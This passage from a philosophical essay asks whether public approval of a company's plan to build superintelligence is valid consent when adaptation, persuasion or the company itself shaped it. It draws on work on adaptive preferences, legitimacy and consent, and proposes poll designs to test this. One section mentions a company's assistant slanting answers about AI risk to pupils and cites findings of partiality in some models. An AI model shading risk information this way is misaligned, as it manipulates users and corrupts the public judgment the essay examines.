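- The nurse knows that governments could enforce a ban, but she doubts that they will agree on one. She would still prefer that nobody built superintelligence. Since somebody probably will, she would rather it was this company than a more reckless one.

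Only the translator has an adaptive preference in Enoch's sense. The bus driver has a mistaken belief about what is possible, and accurate information would change his answer. The fox also has a false belief, but it is about how the grapes taste. He acquired it by something like wishful thinking, since being out of reach is no evidence of being sour. If the translator now expects superintelligent machines to be kind, and nothing she has learned supports this, her optimism also comes from something like wishful thinking.

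The nurse has made a reasoned compromise, and her wants are as much her own as anyone's. But she has agreed only to this company rather than a reckless one, which is less than the company would like. She hasn't agreed to the race that leaves her with that choice, any more than a poor man who sells a kidney agrees to his poverty.

Her case also differs from the fable because public opinion partly determines whether anyone can stop superintelligence, whereas the fox's opinion has no effect on the height of the grapes. If most voters are like the nurse, each of them may correctly expect the others to accept superintelligence, and a ban that most of them want will never get started. The poll then records their approval, and politicians read it as further proof that a ban is hopeless. Anyone judging public approval should therefore be wary of approval that rests on a prediction about how everybody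 else will answer.

### Where the fault might lie

If adaptation makes the translator's approval count for less, we need to explain why. Philosophers have looked for the explanation in how such a preference forms, what purpose it serves, what options the person had, and whether anyone wronged her.

Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy but thinks Elster never properly explained why. Colburn's explanation is that these preferences result from covert influence, a cause the person is necessarily unaware of, which prevents her from deciding on them for herself. This resembles the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, except that nobody has to be hiding the cause.

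The word "necessarily" limits the test. Enoch observes that causes we don't notice shape many of our preferences, perhaps all of them, so unawareness alone can't be the problem. Colburn's test seems to concern causes that couldn't influence the person if she recognized them. Suppose a friend tells the translator that she came to approve because opposing the inevitable was making her miserable. If she is appalled and changes her mind, the influence was covert. If she says "Yes, obviously" and still approves, Colburn's test gives no reason to discount her answer, even though she would never have approved if she had thought a ban could work.

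Another view is that some preferences are defective because of their content. For example, nobody could autonomously want to go hungry so that her husband can overeat. Enoch rejects this view for several reasons. If someone unjustly brainwashed you into having better values, those values would be admirable but still not properly yours. And almost any preference could be autonomous given the right history. A woman might go hungry for her husband out of love, for instance, in a place where nobody expected it of her. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, makes a similar point with Virginia Woolf's "Angel in the House", a woman who always takes the worst piece of chicken and sits in the draught. If a man in a fairly equal society had reached the same preferences by reflection, we might find them strange but almost admirable.

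The content test has another drawback when applied to approval of superintelligence. A judge would first have to know whether superintelligence is worth wanting, and she consulted the public because people disagree about that.

Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, looks instead at the options a person had. Her account requires that some of the available options were good, but not that the person chose a good one. Pettigrew's example of a lesbian in Britain in 2012 shows the appeal of this approach. She prefers to stay unmarried because the law doesn't let her marry the person she loves. There is nothing wrong with preferring to stay unmarried, but Parliament would have learned little from surveying women like her about whether they would want to marry if the law allowed it.

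This test suits public approval quite well, because a judge can apply it without deciding whether superintelligence is good. She can ask whether people had a serious alternative, such as a slower programme, medical AI with narrower abilities, or an enforceable ban. She still has to decide which alternatives were good enough, and people may disagree with her. For example, a voter who thought hard about three options before picking one won't be persuaded by a philosopher who considers the other two worthless.

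Under Enoch's own test, a preference isn't fully autonomous if unjust treatment of the person caused it in the right way, as in the case of the woman who goes hungry. He needs the words "in the right way" because injustice can cause a preference without making it less autonomous. Suppose a kidnapper locks you in a room for years with only a piano, and you come to love playing. You wouldn't have the preference without the crime, but the injustice of your imprisonment seems irrelevant to it, and after your release the love of the piano is your own. Enoch admits that he can't define the right kind of causal connection, though he thinks we can often recognise the wrong kind.

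Under his test, the more serious the injustice and the more it contributed to a preference, the less autonomous that preference is. A person can also undo this loss of autonomy by making the preference her own, perhaps by understanding how she got it and endorsing it anyway.

On this test, the translator's approval may be perfectly good. Enoch thinks that if a would-be composer lets you take her instruments because she has convinced herself to give up music, you aren't stealing them, since nobody wronged her. But if somebody lied to her about her talent, her permission may lack its full force, even if the liar wasn't you. If the translator gave up hope because of an honest report about how hard a ban would be to enforce, she is like the composer whom nobody wronged. If she gave up because a developer told her that no government could stop the technology, and the developer knew better, a judge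 has a reason under Enoch's test to discount her approval. The same reason applies when a different company, which merely benefits from the lie, asks for her consent.

### Two objections to the injustice test

Pettigrew first argues that people can form preferences under oppression and still act autonomously on them. Suppose, for example, that a gay man in a violently homophobic society values self-sufficiency and wants to fix things by himself. He can't stop street attacks or police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time, he comes to value working with the others, and it becomes part of what gives his life meaning. He would now choose to end the oppression with them even if he could do it alone. He formed this preference because oppression made it impossible to succeed alone, yet Pettigrew hesitates to say that his choices aren't autonomous.

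In a second case, a society holds that boys are naturally wise and never corrects them, while it raises girls with a sensible mix of freedom and criticism. The arrangement is unjust because it denies that women have a sound moral sense of their own. But the girls grow up with decent values, adapted to the restrictions on them, while the boys grow up with rotten ones. It would be strange to say that the women, rather than the men, lack autonomy.

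Enoch could reply that the activist may have made his preference his own, since he knows why he joined the group. The girls, in turn, may be like the kidnapped pianist, because the part of their upbringing that formed their values was good for them, and the insulting theory behind it may have had little to do with the result. These replies save the test but make it less useful. Before discounting an approval with an injustice in its history, a judge also has to work out whether the injustice distorted the approval and whether people have since reconsidered.

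Pettigrew's second objection is that the test may be circular. We call a society unjust partly because it leaves people's preferences unsatisfied, or satisfies only preferences that they have in the wrong way. But Enoch decides whether people have their preferences in the wrong way by asking whether the society is unjust. Pettigrew imagines a society where women's roles involve caring for others and men's roles reward looking after themselves. The women grow moderately altruistic and the men moderately selfish, so everybody gets a role that suits them. Neither set of preferences is irrational or bad. If the preferences count, the society is giving people what they want and we would hesitate to call it oppressive, but if they don't, it may be deeply oppressive. On Enoch's view, whether they count depends on whether the society is oppressive, so Pettigrew thinks there might be no answer at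 all, rather than one that is hard to discover.

The company in the original example could produce this situation on purpose. Suppose its eight years of cheap assistants leave people happy to have machines make decisions for them, and it then proposes building a superintelligence to make those decisions. Building it would wrong people if their approval didn't count, and their approval wouldn't count if the company had wronged them by shaping their wants. But if they are glad to have these wants and superintelligence would satisfy them, it is hard to say how the shaping wronged them.

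Enoch partly anticipates the problem. He says the injustice can't simply be the loss of autonomy it is supposed to explain, though it can be an earlier attack on someone's autonomy. A critic of the company can meet this condition by finding a wrong that doesn't depend on whether people's approval counts, such as lying about whether a ban could work or illegally suppressing safety findings. If the critic finds no such wrong, the injustice test can't settle the matter, even if the eight years make us uneasy.

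### How the preference formed

Pettigrew now has a proposal of his own. Pettigrew (2026), in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, a paper due to appear in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that when unjust social pressure produces a preference, the mechanism determines whether the preference can support effective consent. His article for general readers, the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, explains the idea with three cases. (The APA is the American Philosophical Association.)

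In the first case, you offer a visitor an ornament he has admired. You want him to have it, because you always want other people to have what they want. But you became like this because your family punished you whenever you asked for anything for yourself. It was safer to have unselfish wants than to pretend to have them, because someone who is pretending may slip up. Pettigrew thinks the visitor does something wrong if he takes the ornament, though it isn't as bad as taking it without an offer, and certainly not as bad as threatening you to get it.

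In the second case, you have an illness that will leave you unable to work, and you agree to an experimental operation that may cure or kill you. You agree because films, schools, politicians and your parents have all taught you that only a productive life is worth living. Although nobody threatened you, Pettigrew suggests that your consent isn't completely effective and that a surgeon who goes ahead doesn't act well.

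The third case is about Holt, who has never wanted children. Holt's society punishes childless people and Holt's partner adds to the pressure, so Holt has a child while still not wanting one. Raising the child changes Holt. Games that once looked dull now seem like a way to bond, and correcting the child's behaviour no longer feels authoritarian. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, this consent is fully effective, even though Holt would never have come to want one without unjust pressure.

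Pettigrew explains the difference by how much room each mechanism leaves people to make up their own minds. The threat of punishment leaves little room to decide whether to be unselfish. A society that teaches only one view of work may leave people room to think, but it deprives them of other ideas to think with. Holt's partner forced Holt into contact with a child but didn't determine what Holt would make of it. He calls this mechanism attention and compares Holt to an Iris Murdoch character who thinks hard about her daughter-in-law and comes to see her as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar.

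The proposal handles the case of the gay activist better than Enoch's test does, because he could watch his allies at work and judge for himself. It also gives a judge something to investigate even when everyone agrees that there was unjust pressure. But Pettigrew doesn't try to explain why the pressure has to be social and unjust, so the proposal is little help in judging a lawful campaign or a real technological race. Room to make up your own mind is also a matter of degree, and it is hard to say how much is enough. Holt's case supports only the second consent. Whether the change in Holt could excuse the pressure to have the first child is a question about approval given after the act.

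If unjust pressure did play a part, the translator looks more like the surgery patient than like Holt. If every source she saw treated superintelligence as certain, she lacked what she needed to think about a future without it. Her change of heart may also have protected her from distress, much as the unselfish wants protected the ornament's owner from punishment, though nobody was threatening the translator. She can't have learned to value superintelligence by attending closely to it, because it doesn't exist yet. Years of using a helpful assistant might teach someone to appreciate assistants, but they can't acquaint her with a system that greatly outperforms all humans.

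An opponent of superintelligence can also lack alternatives. If all their friends think it means certain death, they may have had just as little chance to consider that it might go well.

### Whether the label is worth using

Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017) that preferences don't lose their authority just because they are adaptive. If he is right, a critic who wants to discount the translator's approval needs to find some fault with it other than its being adaptive.

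Enoch is closer to this position than his subject suggests. He thinks adapting is often sensible, and sometimes a way of surviving. It troubles him because people adapt for the wrong kind of reason. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the translator's distress gave her a reason to want to want superintelligence, but it didn't make superintelligence any better. He doesn't think adapting for such a reason makes a preference less autonomous, and the would-be composer's permission was valid.

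This suggests a compromise with Dorsey. Adaptation alone doesn't invalidate the translator's consent. But her yes is weak evidence that superintelligence is worth having, for the same reason that the residents' liking for cars was weak evidence for the council's roads. In a poll meant to inform a legislature, this weakness matters even if her consent is valid.

Some critics also find the label insulting. Telling a woman that her preference is adaptive seems to imply that she doesn't know her own mind, and the people who say so often have more power than she does. Disabled people who report that their lives are good are sometimes told that they have merely adapted, as if having the experience disqualified them from describing it. An AI company could likewise say that its opponents' views are merely adaptations.

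Terlazzo designed her account partly to meet this complaint, by criticising the options people have rather than what they choose. Enoch gives two answers. First, if a preference isn't autonomous, the fault lies in the person's situation and perhaps in whoever put her there, and it doesn't follow that she is less of an agent. Second, philosophers who work out which preferences are autonomous aren't announcing it to anybody, and it may be wise never to do so. The second answer doesn't help a judge of public approval, who has to publish her verdict. She can avoid most of the insult by criticising the poll, for example by reporting that it offered no way to choose a ban. If she reported instead that eleven million people had adapted, she would be diagnosing them without any way of knowing who they were.

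Enoch also argues that depriving someone of the best option she has, without improving the others, adds insult to injury. If there is no way to stop superintelligence, a judge who disregards the nurse's answer takes away the only influence she has over who builds it. Her answer should count in deciding which developer to license, but not in deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence at all.

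### Follow-up questions for a poll

A pollster can identify people like the bus driver and the nurse with one extra question. Suppose 62% of the public approve of the company's plan, and the pollster asks them, "If governments could reliably stop everyone from building superintelligence, would you want them to?" If 20 of the 62 points come from people who say yes, only 42% of the public still want superintelligence when they can imagine avoiding it. If the threshold is 60%, the company has enough support to be the one that builds superintelligence if somebody must, but not enough to build it if nobody has to.

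The pollster could separate the bus drivers from the nurses by splitting a new sample, as in the test of the cure claim, and giving one half accurate information about how governments might enforce a ban. If approval were 54% in that half and 62% in the other, about 8 points of approval would depend on not knowing that a ban could work. The remaining 12 of the 20 points would probably come from people who know a ban could work but don't expect one.

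Neither question identifies the translator, who says she would want superintelligence in any case. An enthusiast who has wanted it since childhood would say the same. To detect adaptation, the pollster could ask both halves how likely superintelligence is to cure major diseases. The information about enforcement has nothing to do with medicine, so it shouldn't affect the answers. If people who learn that a ban could work become less confident about cures, some of their confidence may have come from thinking they had no choice.

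People who hadn't adapted might also become less optimistic, because they could reason that governments would only consider a ban if the technology were dangerous. Asking about the harmless benefits of an unrelated technology would show whether the information had merely put people in a gloomier mood. Unchanged answers about cures would be hard to interpret too, since they could mean either that few people have adapted or that many have adapted thoroughly. The translator took a couple of years to change her mind, and five minutes of reading about treaties may not be enough to bring her old hopes back.

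## Deciding whether it matters that the asker did the shaping

So far, judging the translator's approval has mostly meant asking about her situation, such as what she believed, what options she had and whether anyone had wronged her. The company's critics often object more bluntly that it worked on people until they wanted superintelligence and then asked them what they wanted. We can test whether this objection adds anything by holding the change in people's minds fixed and varying only who caused it.

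Suppose three similar towns see the same film about superintelligent machines that cure diseases. The film is one-sided but contains nothing false. In each town, approval of the company's plan rises from 44% to 62%, because viewers now find cures easier to picture than disasters.

- In the company town, the company paid for the film in order to raise approval.
- In the studio town, a film studio with no stake in AI made it to sell tickets.
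- In the accident town, a fault in a broadcaster's scheduling software kept repeating it all winter.

An interviewer who met people from all three towns couldn't tell who came from which. If the force of consent depends only on the state of the person who gives it, the company has the same permission, or lack of it, in all three towns. But the company seems to have less right to cite the poll in the company town, and the critic needs to explain why.

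### Acceptance that power produced

The best-known explanation comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams and concerns states rather than companies. His *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) calls securing order, safety and trust the first political question, because people must settle it before they can settle any other. A tyrant can keep order by terror, but then people need protection from the tyrant. Williams therefore thinks a state must offer everyone it rules a justification of its power, and that having the power isn't one. He calls this the basic legitimation demand.

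The demand arises when one side coerces another and claims that the other would be wrong to fight back. Ancient Sparta made no such claim about the Helots, a people it had enslaved. For a time, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war against them when they took office. Williams regards this as warfare inside a border, because Sparta treated the Helots as enemies and claimed no authority over them.

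A ruler could easily meet the demand by training people to accept whatever justification he offers. Williams rules this out with what he calls the critical theory principle, which says that people's acceptance of a justification for a coercive power doesn't count in the power's favour if that power produced the acceptance. He thinks the principle is easy to apply when people accept a story about why their race or sex should have less power than another. The principle doesn't show that the power is unjustified, since there may be other good arguments for it.

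Williams calls the principle sound but admits it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by". In an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he described someone who discovers that another person's power is the only reason she accepts a moral claim. Few people in the company town fit that description, because most of those who approve would have approved without the film, and the rest presumably had some other reason to find cures attractive.

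### From a coercive state to a persuasive company

The company doesn't coerce anyone by paying for a film, so on a literal reading the principle doesn't apply to it. But Williams sometimes wrote more loosely. He expected people to recognise some accepted institutions as "more subtle forms of coercion", and the passage in the earlier book mentions power but not coercion. In *Critical Responsiveness*, Rossi (2024) extends the principle to non-coercive political power because he thinks the word "coercive" misleadingly suggests that the worry is about violence.

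Dropping the word isn't enough to make the principle fit every persuader. A baker's advertisements may help persuade customers to like his bread, but nobody thinks this makes their liking worthless. They can eat something else, and he doesn't rule them. The company is somewhere between the baker and the state. Unlike the state, it claims no right to obedience, but it wants to impose a danger on people whether or not they approve, and they can't escape that danger by buying from someone else.

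The company also differs from an indoctrinating state, which uses its power over citizens to teach them that the same power is justified. The company changed minds in the town with money and a film, but the power that needs justifying is control of a superintelligence that nobody has built. The case becomes circular only if the approval also protects the position the company already holds, for instance because the legislature cites the poll when it renews the company's contract to supply schools. Otherwise the principle applies to the company only by analogy, and the strength of that analogy depends on the reason behind the principle.

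### A judge in its own case

Rossi's reason is that the powerful shouldn't influence culture in ways that let them judge their own affairs. He compares this to a journal editor who lets a scholar referee her own paper. The scholar might be the paper's best critic, and her report might be correct, but the editor would be reckless to rely on it because self-refereeing tends not to produce accurate reports. Similarly, the belief that "father knows best" isn't reliable if people acquired it in a family that the father ran. Rossi objects to this arrangement because it is a bad way to find out whether father knows best, not because it is unfair.

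Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene, whose argument Rossi discusses, see nothing wrong with power that produces its own acceptance. They follow the sociologist Max Weber, for whom rule is legitimate if the people under it think it rightful. On their reading, a ruler's power is legitimate when his subjects see it as matching their values, even if he helped instil them. They argue that Williams can't object to this without relying on a moral rule, which he wanted to avoid, or assuming the view of legitimacy he is trying to establish. He could instead try to show that such a ruler hasn't really answered the first political question, but they think this would be very hard.

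Rossi takes this further option, arguing that if those in charge have distorted people's picture of society, people can't tell whether they live under a political order or a disguised form of warfare. He suggests that apartheid in South Africa may have been such a case, since it drew support from official stories about ethnic origins that historical evidence easily refutes.

Rossi's reason distinguishes the three towns less clearly than the critic might hope. An editor wouldn't rely on a report that somebody wrote by tossing coins, either. The studio chose its scenes to sell tickets and the faulty software chose nothing, so neither was more likely than the company to give people an accurate view of superintelligence. Over many films, though, the effects of accidents and studios partly cancel out, because accidents will sometimes raise approval of superintelligence and sometimes lower it,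 and studios make disaster films as well as hopeful ones. The company always pushes approval in the same direction. This is a good reason to worry about an asker that supplies much of what people hear, but a weak one if it supplies a single film among hundreds.

Rossi also treats the problem as a matter of degree. Every society passes on beliefs that began with its own institutions, and he thinks people often accept them without reasoning badly. He becomes suspicious when those who spread the beliefs hold far more power than others. He accepts that this is, put crudely, an argument against hierarchy in general, including in families. Someone who finds that too sweeping could still apply his reasoning to a very rich company with an obvious interest in the answer.

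### People whom power influences but doesn't dominate

Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, agrees that Williams's principle is about how people form beliefs, but argues that this is its flaw. Williams wanted to distinguish political rule from domination, and Aytac thinks people can form beliefs in the circular way the principle condemns without anyone dominating them.

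In Aytac's example, a ruler discriminates against one group, the outsiders. This gives the rest, the insiders, a strong feeling of belonging with the ruler, which leads them to accept her claim to rule. Their acceptance fails Williams's test because her power produced it, but she exercised that power over the outsiders. Aytac compares the insiders to someone who becomes careless about walking home at night after the police arrest a violent man. The arrest has influenced her, perhaps irrationally, but the police haven't coerced her. The ruler needn't be deceiving the insiders either, because she may share their bias.

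Aytac therefore adds a condition. Acceptance doesn't count if the power in question is its only cause and someone exercises that power, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is at stake. Compulsory schools that indoctrinate children meet this condition because the state forces the children to attend. Censorship also meets it. A state that frightens newspapers into silence directly coerces only the newspapers, but Aytac counts this as indirect coercion of readers because the state deprives them of information that it keeps for itself.

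The company's film passes Aytac's revised test if it merely leaves out some risks that viewers could read about elsewhere. It might not pass if the company could stop viewers from reading about those risks.

His criticism does more damage to a theory of when states dominate people than to the use of approval as evidence. Even if the insiders are free, their approval would still give an outsider poor evidence of whether the ruler is good.

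### A complaint against the asker

The source might also matter because people can have a complaint against the particular party that wants their consent. In *Why does duress undermine consent?* (2019), Dougherty describes a customer who wants to enter the VIP area of a nightclub. In one version, he says he will stop coming if the owner refuses. In the other, he says he will spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000, and the club is short of money, so the owner gives in. She acts just as voluntarily in both versions, but Dougherty thinks her consent is valid only in the first. The customer is free to take his money elsewhere, but he wrongs her by threatening to lie about her.

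He generalises this into the complaint principle. Consent normally fails if a person gives it only because somebody has attached a penalty to refusing, and she has a legitimate complaint about how that penalty changed her incentives. If the asker later defends himself by saying she consented, she can answer that he got her consent by wronging her.

One of Dougherty's cases shows how the source can matter when the pressure stays the same. A bully threatens to smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. The bystander can't stop the bully, so the woman asks the bystander to smash the teapot. Dougherty thinks the bystander has her valid consent, because he is doing what she most wants him to do in circumstances he can't control. If the bully had used the threat to get permission to smash the teapot himself, her consent would not have been valid, because she most wants him to leave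 her crockery alone.

However, an asker's innocence isn't always enough. In another case, a bully will smash a man's glasses unless the man asks a stranger to pinch him. The bully doesn't care whether the stranger does it. If the stranger knows this, he knows that the man doesn't want to be pinched, and he would wrong the man by pinching him.

Dougherty discusses only people who know the penalty for refusing, so anyone who applies his principle to persuasion has to extend it. They first have to find a legitimate complaint. The cure advertisement's unsupported date is grounds for one, but an honest lecture isn't, and a one-sided film probably isn't either.

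They also have to account for a difference between threats and persuasion. The woman with the teapot would tell the bully to stop if she could control him, whereas a persuaded viewer who could control the company would tell it to start building. The viewer's request is sincere in a way that a threatened person's isn't. So even when persuasion wrongs people, their consent doesn't necessarily fail for the same reason as consent given under threat.

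The principle does help to separate the company town from the studio town if we suppose that the film also gave a false date for the cures. People in the studio town have a complaint against the studio, and the company can say that it didn't mislead anyone. But if the company knows the date is false and commissions a poll anyway, it is in much the same position as the stranger who knows about the glasses. It can't undo the film, but it could publish a correction.

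### Keeping what a wrong has won

The critic may also say that nobody should benefit from their own wrongdoing. This is close to Dougherty's point that a bully who threatens someone into consenting to a pinch can't defend the pinch by citing that consent. But objecting to the asker benefiting is different from doubting the consent.

Suppose two students get full marks on an exam because they saw the answers beforehand. One stole the answers and the other found them in a library book. Neither mark measures what the student knows, so the teacher should disregard both, but only the thief deserves punishment. Similarly, if approval in the company town and the studio town depends equally on a false date, a judge should discount it equally in both. Accepting the company town's approval would also reward the company for lying and encourage it to lie again. Fining the company or giving the licence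 to another developer would deal with that problem, and neither remedy requires the judge to decide whether the public's consent was valid.

A company can also evade a rule against profiting from its own wrongs by leaving the lies to others. If each developer may rely on approval produced by a rival's lies, the industry as a whole still benefits from the lying. A judge who hears that the film came from an independent studio should find out who paid for it.

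### A storm that changes people's values

Philosophers who study free will have invented cases that vary the source of a change, much as the three towns do. De Marco and Cyr (2024) discuss several in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. In one, by the philosopher Alfred Mele, a team of psychologists replaces the values of a gentle woman called Sally with those of a killer while she sleeps. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, thinks it over, finds that killing him fits her values, and does it. Many people think she isn't responsible. In another, an electromagnetic storm makes the same change to a woman called Natalie. Many people think she isn't responsible either, even though nobody manipulated her.

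This suggests that only the effect on the person counts. On what De Marco and Cyr call bypassing views, Sally and Natalie lack responsibility partly because the change bypassed their capacity to assess and control their own values. Suppose Natalie had woken up wanting to give her house away. A decent friend would hesitate to accept it, and learning that a storm rather than a psychologist had caused her wish wouldn't reassure him. If consent works in the same way, approval carries the same weight in all three towns.

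Another of Mele's cases supports the opposite view. A goddess creates an embryo, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a particular act thirty years later. Bernie is exactly like Ernie, except that Bernie's embryo formed in the ordinary way. Nothing bypassed Ernie's capacities as he grew up, yet many people think he is less responsible for his act than Bernie. If they are right, it matters that somebody planned the result.

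Xiaofei Liu argues that the natural cases actually favour views on which the manipulator matters. De Marco replies in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* that these cases give a defender of bypassing no reason to switch views.

A film is much milder than what happened to Sally. The viewers are more like Mele's Carl, who has promised himself not to eat snacks and gives in to about 5% of his urges, though he could resist all of them. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge arose normally or came from a hidden message. By the same reasoning, viewers who could have resisted the film are responsible for their answers in all three towns.

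But responsibility isn't the same as consent. The nightclub owner acts equally voluntarily under either threat, but only one leaves the customer with valid permission. Natalie's case shows that a change can spoil someone's decision even when nobody is to blame for the change, but blame could still affect who may rely on the decision.

Gideon Yaffe, whose work De Marco and Cyr also discuss, explains how a manipulator can restrict someone more than bad luck does. He imagines a prisoner whom a monarch raises in a dark room to make him docile, and another who grows up in similar conditions by misfortune. If the unlucky prisoner begins to think for himself, nobody stops him. The monarch watches his prisoner and would correct him if he did the same, so that prisoner has fewer possible lives open to him. De Marco and Cyr object that this can't explain every case, because Sally seems just as unfree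 if the psychologists die immediately after changing her values.

Still, Yaffe's explanation identifies a real difference between the towns. If viewers in the accident town had found the film creepy, approval would have fallen and nobody would have tried to raise it again. In the company town, the company would have made a different film. Approval there is weaker evidence of what people think of superintelligence, because the company would have kept seeking it after people refused. The earlier worry about treating refusal as an obstacle was the same, and it applies even when every message is true.

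However, someone who wants to control an outcome may not be able to. Yaffe also describes a monarch who is determined to prevent a prisoner's rescue but can't control the servants who would have to prevent it. He thinks this monarch doesn't take away the prisoner's freedom. A company that would try anything to win approval is in a similar position if its opponents can answer it freely.

### Preferences that nobody has touched

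The company's defenders may reply that the critic is comparing the public with one that doesn't exist. If politics and institutions shape every preference, the company had no untouched opinion to spoil.

The political theorist Lisa Disch gives the most developed version of this reply in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011). Disch writes that public opinion researchers expect good representatives to respond to what citizens want, but also find that what citizens want depends on the context. If researchers keep the expectation, the finding seems to show that citizens aren't competent or that mass democracy doesn't work. Disch calls this the dilemma of democratic competence and blames the expectation rather than the citizens.

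In an interview with a Czech philosophy journal (Disch, Broučková and Bíba 2025), Disch traces the problem to older surveys that found people knew little about politics. The political scientists who ran those surveys inferred that democratic representation was a fraud, because people had no opinions or preferences to represent. Disch rejects that inference and argues that representation is a form of mobilisation, in which representatives help form the preferences they then represent.

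Suppose thousands of renters in a city have never thought of themselves as a group. A candidate proposes a limit on rent increases and calls her supporters "the tenants". Within a year, they have an association, a list of demands and strong views about the limit. She helped create the preference she now claims to represent, and she gains votes from it. It would be strange to conclude that she doesn't represent them, or that their real preference is the indifference they felt before.

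Campaigners for women's suffrage also changed people's minds, and they stood to gain the right they were asking for. A rule that discounted all approval an asker had produced would have discounted the support they won. Rossi could answer that his suspicion doesn't apply to the suffragists because they had little power. But that answer depends on how much power the asker has, not just on the fact that it is the asker.

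Williams would agree with part of this. He thinks our political convictions come largely from historical conditions, through an obscure mixture of beliefs, passions and interests, and that it would be naive to regard them as products of pure moral reason. But he sees no reason to give them up. His critical theory principle therefore doesn't rule out a preference just because it has a history, since that would rule out every political view.

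Disch's argument also applies to counterfactual support. Without the film, the 44% approval would have been no purer than the 62% approval now, because other people's films and arguments would have shaped it too.

### Reflexivity, and what silence can mean

Disch proposes judging representation by its reflexivity rather than by whether people's preferences are untouched. Roughly, a system is reflexive to the extent that it draws out people's objections to what others claim on their behalf and takes those objections into account. She applies this measure to the whole system, so the rival parties, newspapers and associations around a representative matter too.

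To judge the tenants' candidate in this way, one would ask what happens when some tenants say she doesn't speak for them, perhaps because they prefer more building to a limit on rents. If they can get a hearing, find a rival and make the candidate change her programme, the system is working fairly well, even though she helped create the tenants' movement. When the company announces that the public wants superintelligence, one can similarly ask whether people who disagree have any effective way to say so.

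The obvious objection to reflexivity is that it can't rule out successful manipulation, because people who are manipulated well enough won't object. The company could cite a low number of complaints as proof that everyone is satisfied. But few complaints might mean that people considered the plan and liked it, or that the company kept them from thinking of objections.

One could defend reflexivity by saying that a judge should look at whether anyone had both the means and a motive to provoke objections, rather than count the objections. A manipulator usually has rivals who would gain by telling people what he is doing, and even very successful manipulation is hard to keep up while they do. This defence is reasonable, but it fails if the manipulator decides what the people he has manipulated hear, because his rivals then can't reach them.

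### Who controlled the reply

Whoever judges the approval should therefore ask whether the asker also controlled people's means of contesting its message, which is a narrower test than whether it shaped their preference. Candidates and campaigners ordinarily persuade people while others are free to answer them. But an asker that also controls the answers can keep pushing towards a yes without anyone correcting its errors, which was also the worry about a judge in its own case and the watchful monarch.

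Control means being able to decide whether an opponent's reply reaches people. A company that spends ten times as much as its opponents doesn't control the debate just by doing so, because they can still publish a reply, although an extreme difference in money might leave them with nowhere to publish it. The company doesn't control cinemas that will also show other people's films, but it may have control in a school where its assistant is the only one available. If a pupil there asks whether superintelligence could be dangerous, the company's engineers have already decided a good deal about the answer. Finke and Casper found partiality in some companies' models, so this worry isn't fanciful. The company may also control what journalists hear from the institutes they call for comment, if its grants to those institutes come with a right to veto their reports.

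A judge can investigate most of this without knowing what anyone intended. She can check the contracts for exclusive rights and vetoes. She can ask the company's assistant and independent experts the same hundred questions about the risks, and see what the assistant leaves out. She can also find out whether critics tried to reach the company's users and, if so, what happened.

Suppose that in districts with three-quarters of the country's population, schools and clinics had only the company's assistant. In the remaining districts, they also had one from a public body with no stake in superintelligence. The company's campaign raised approval by 21 points in the districts with one assistant and 9 points in those with two, or 18 points nationally. If every district had had both assistants, the effect might have been 9 points everywhere. Approval would then have been 53%, below a 60% threshold,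 rather than 62%.

The judge lets the company keep the 9 points it would have won in open argument, although the company's persuasion produced those too. The estimate could be wrong, because people in the open districts may have been harder to persuade for other reasons, or the public assistant may have been biased. A second commercial assistant wouldn't have been a good substitute for the public one, since its maker might want superintelligence just as much.

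Supporters of a ban have to pass the same test. If a campaign against superintelligence controlled what schools could teach about AI, a poll that favoured a ban would be no more convincing than the company's.

Sometimes a third party controls whether critics can reply. If a government silences them on its own initiative, people's answers are just as poorly informed as if the company had done it, but the company can at least say, like the bystander with the teapot, that it couldn't change the circumstances. It can't say that when its own exclusive contract keeps critics out, because it could let them in before asking for anyone's approval.

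## Deciding whether approval given afterwards can justify the act

A company that expects the public to say no could build superintelligence first and ask people about it later, without letting in its critics or holding a poll beforehand. Suppose approval of the company's plan never rises above 35%, and the chief executive goes ahead anyway because he believes people "will be glad once they have it". He may be right. After some years of living with the system, nine in ten people might refuse to give it up.

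His argument is attractive because we accept similar reasoning from parents. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, gives the example of a parent who makes a child take piano lessons and says "you'll be glad I did it". The philosopher Gerald Dworkin called this future-oriented consent, and described parental control as a wager that the child will later see that the parent was right. Howard thinks the wager has advantages. It depends on what the child will think rather than on an expert's theory of what is good for her, which helps when people disagree about that. It also allows for things whose value people can appreciate only after trying them.

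Children can't yet make such decisions, so somebody has to decide for them. But most of the public are adults who can decide for themselves and haven't agreed. The chief executive is also relying on a prediction that people will be glad afterwards.

### Two believers who change places

In section 39 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines two people of sound mind who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. A psychological process could convert each of them to the other's view against their will, and in time both would sincerely accept their new beliefs. Rawls thinks imposing the process would still be wrong, because paternalism exists to protect people when their own reason fails, and these two are reasoning well.

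The case is persuasive partly because it is symmetrical. If later acceptance justified turning a Catholic into an atheist, it would equally justify turning an atheist into a Catholic, and then changing both back.

Howard discusses a version with one patient and a psychiatrist. The psychiatrist says he may treat her because she will be glad he did. When asked why she will be glad, he can only say that he will have treated her. This explains what will cause her gladness, but it doesn't justify the treatment. The objection resembles Williams's critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a power doesn't count in its favor if the power itself produced that acceptance.

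But Howard thinks Rawls dismisses later attitudes too quickly. All our values have causes, and the patient may come to have good reasons for her new ones. Someone who loves music because her parents made her practise can still explain what is good about music. So Howard allows later approval some role in justifying a decision, but denies that predicting it is ever enough.

### What a later yes can do

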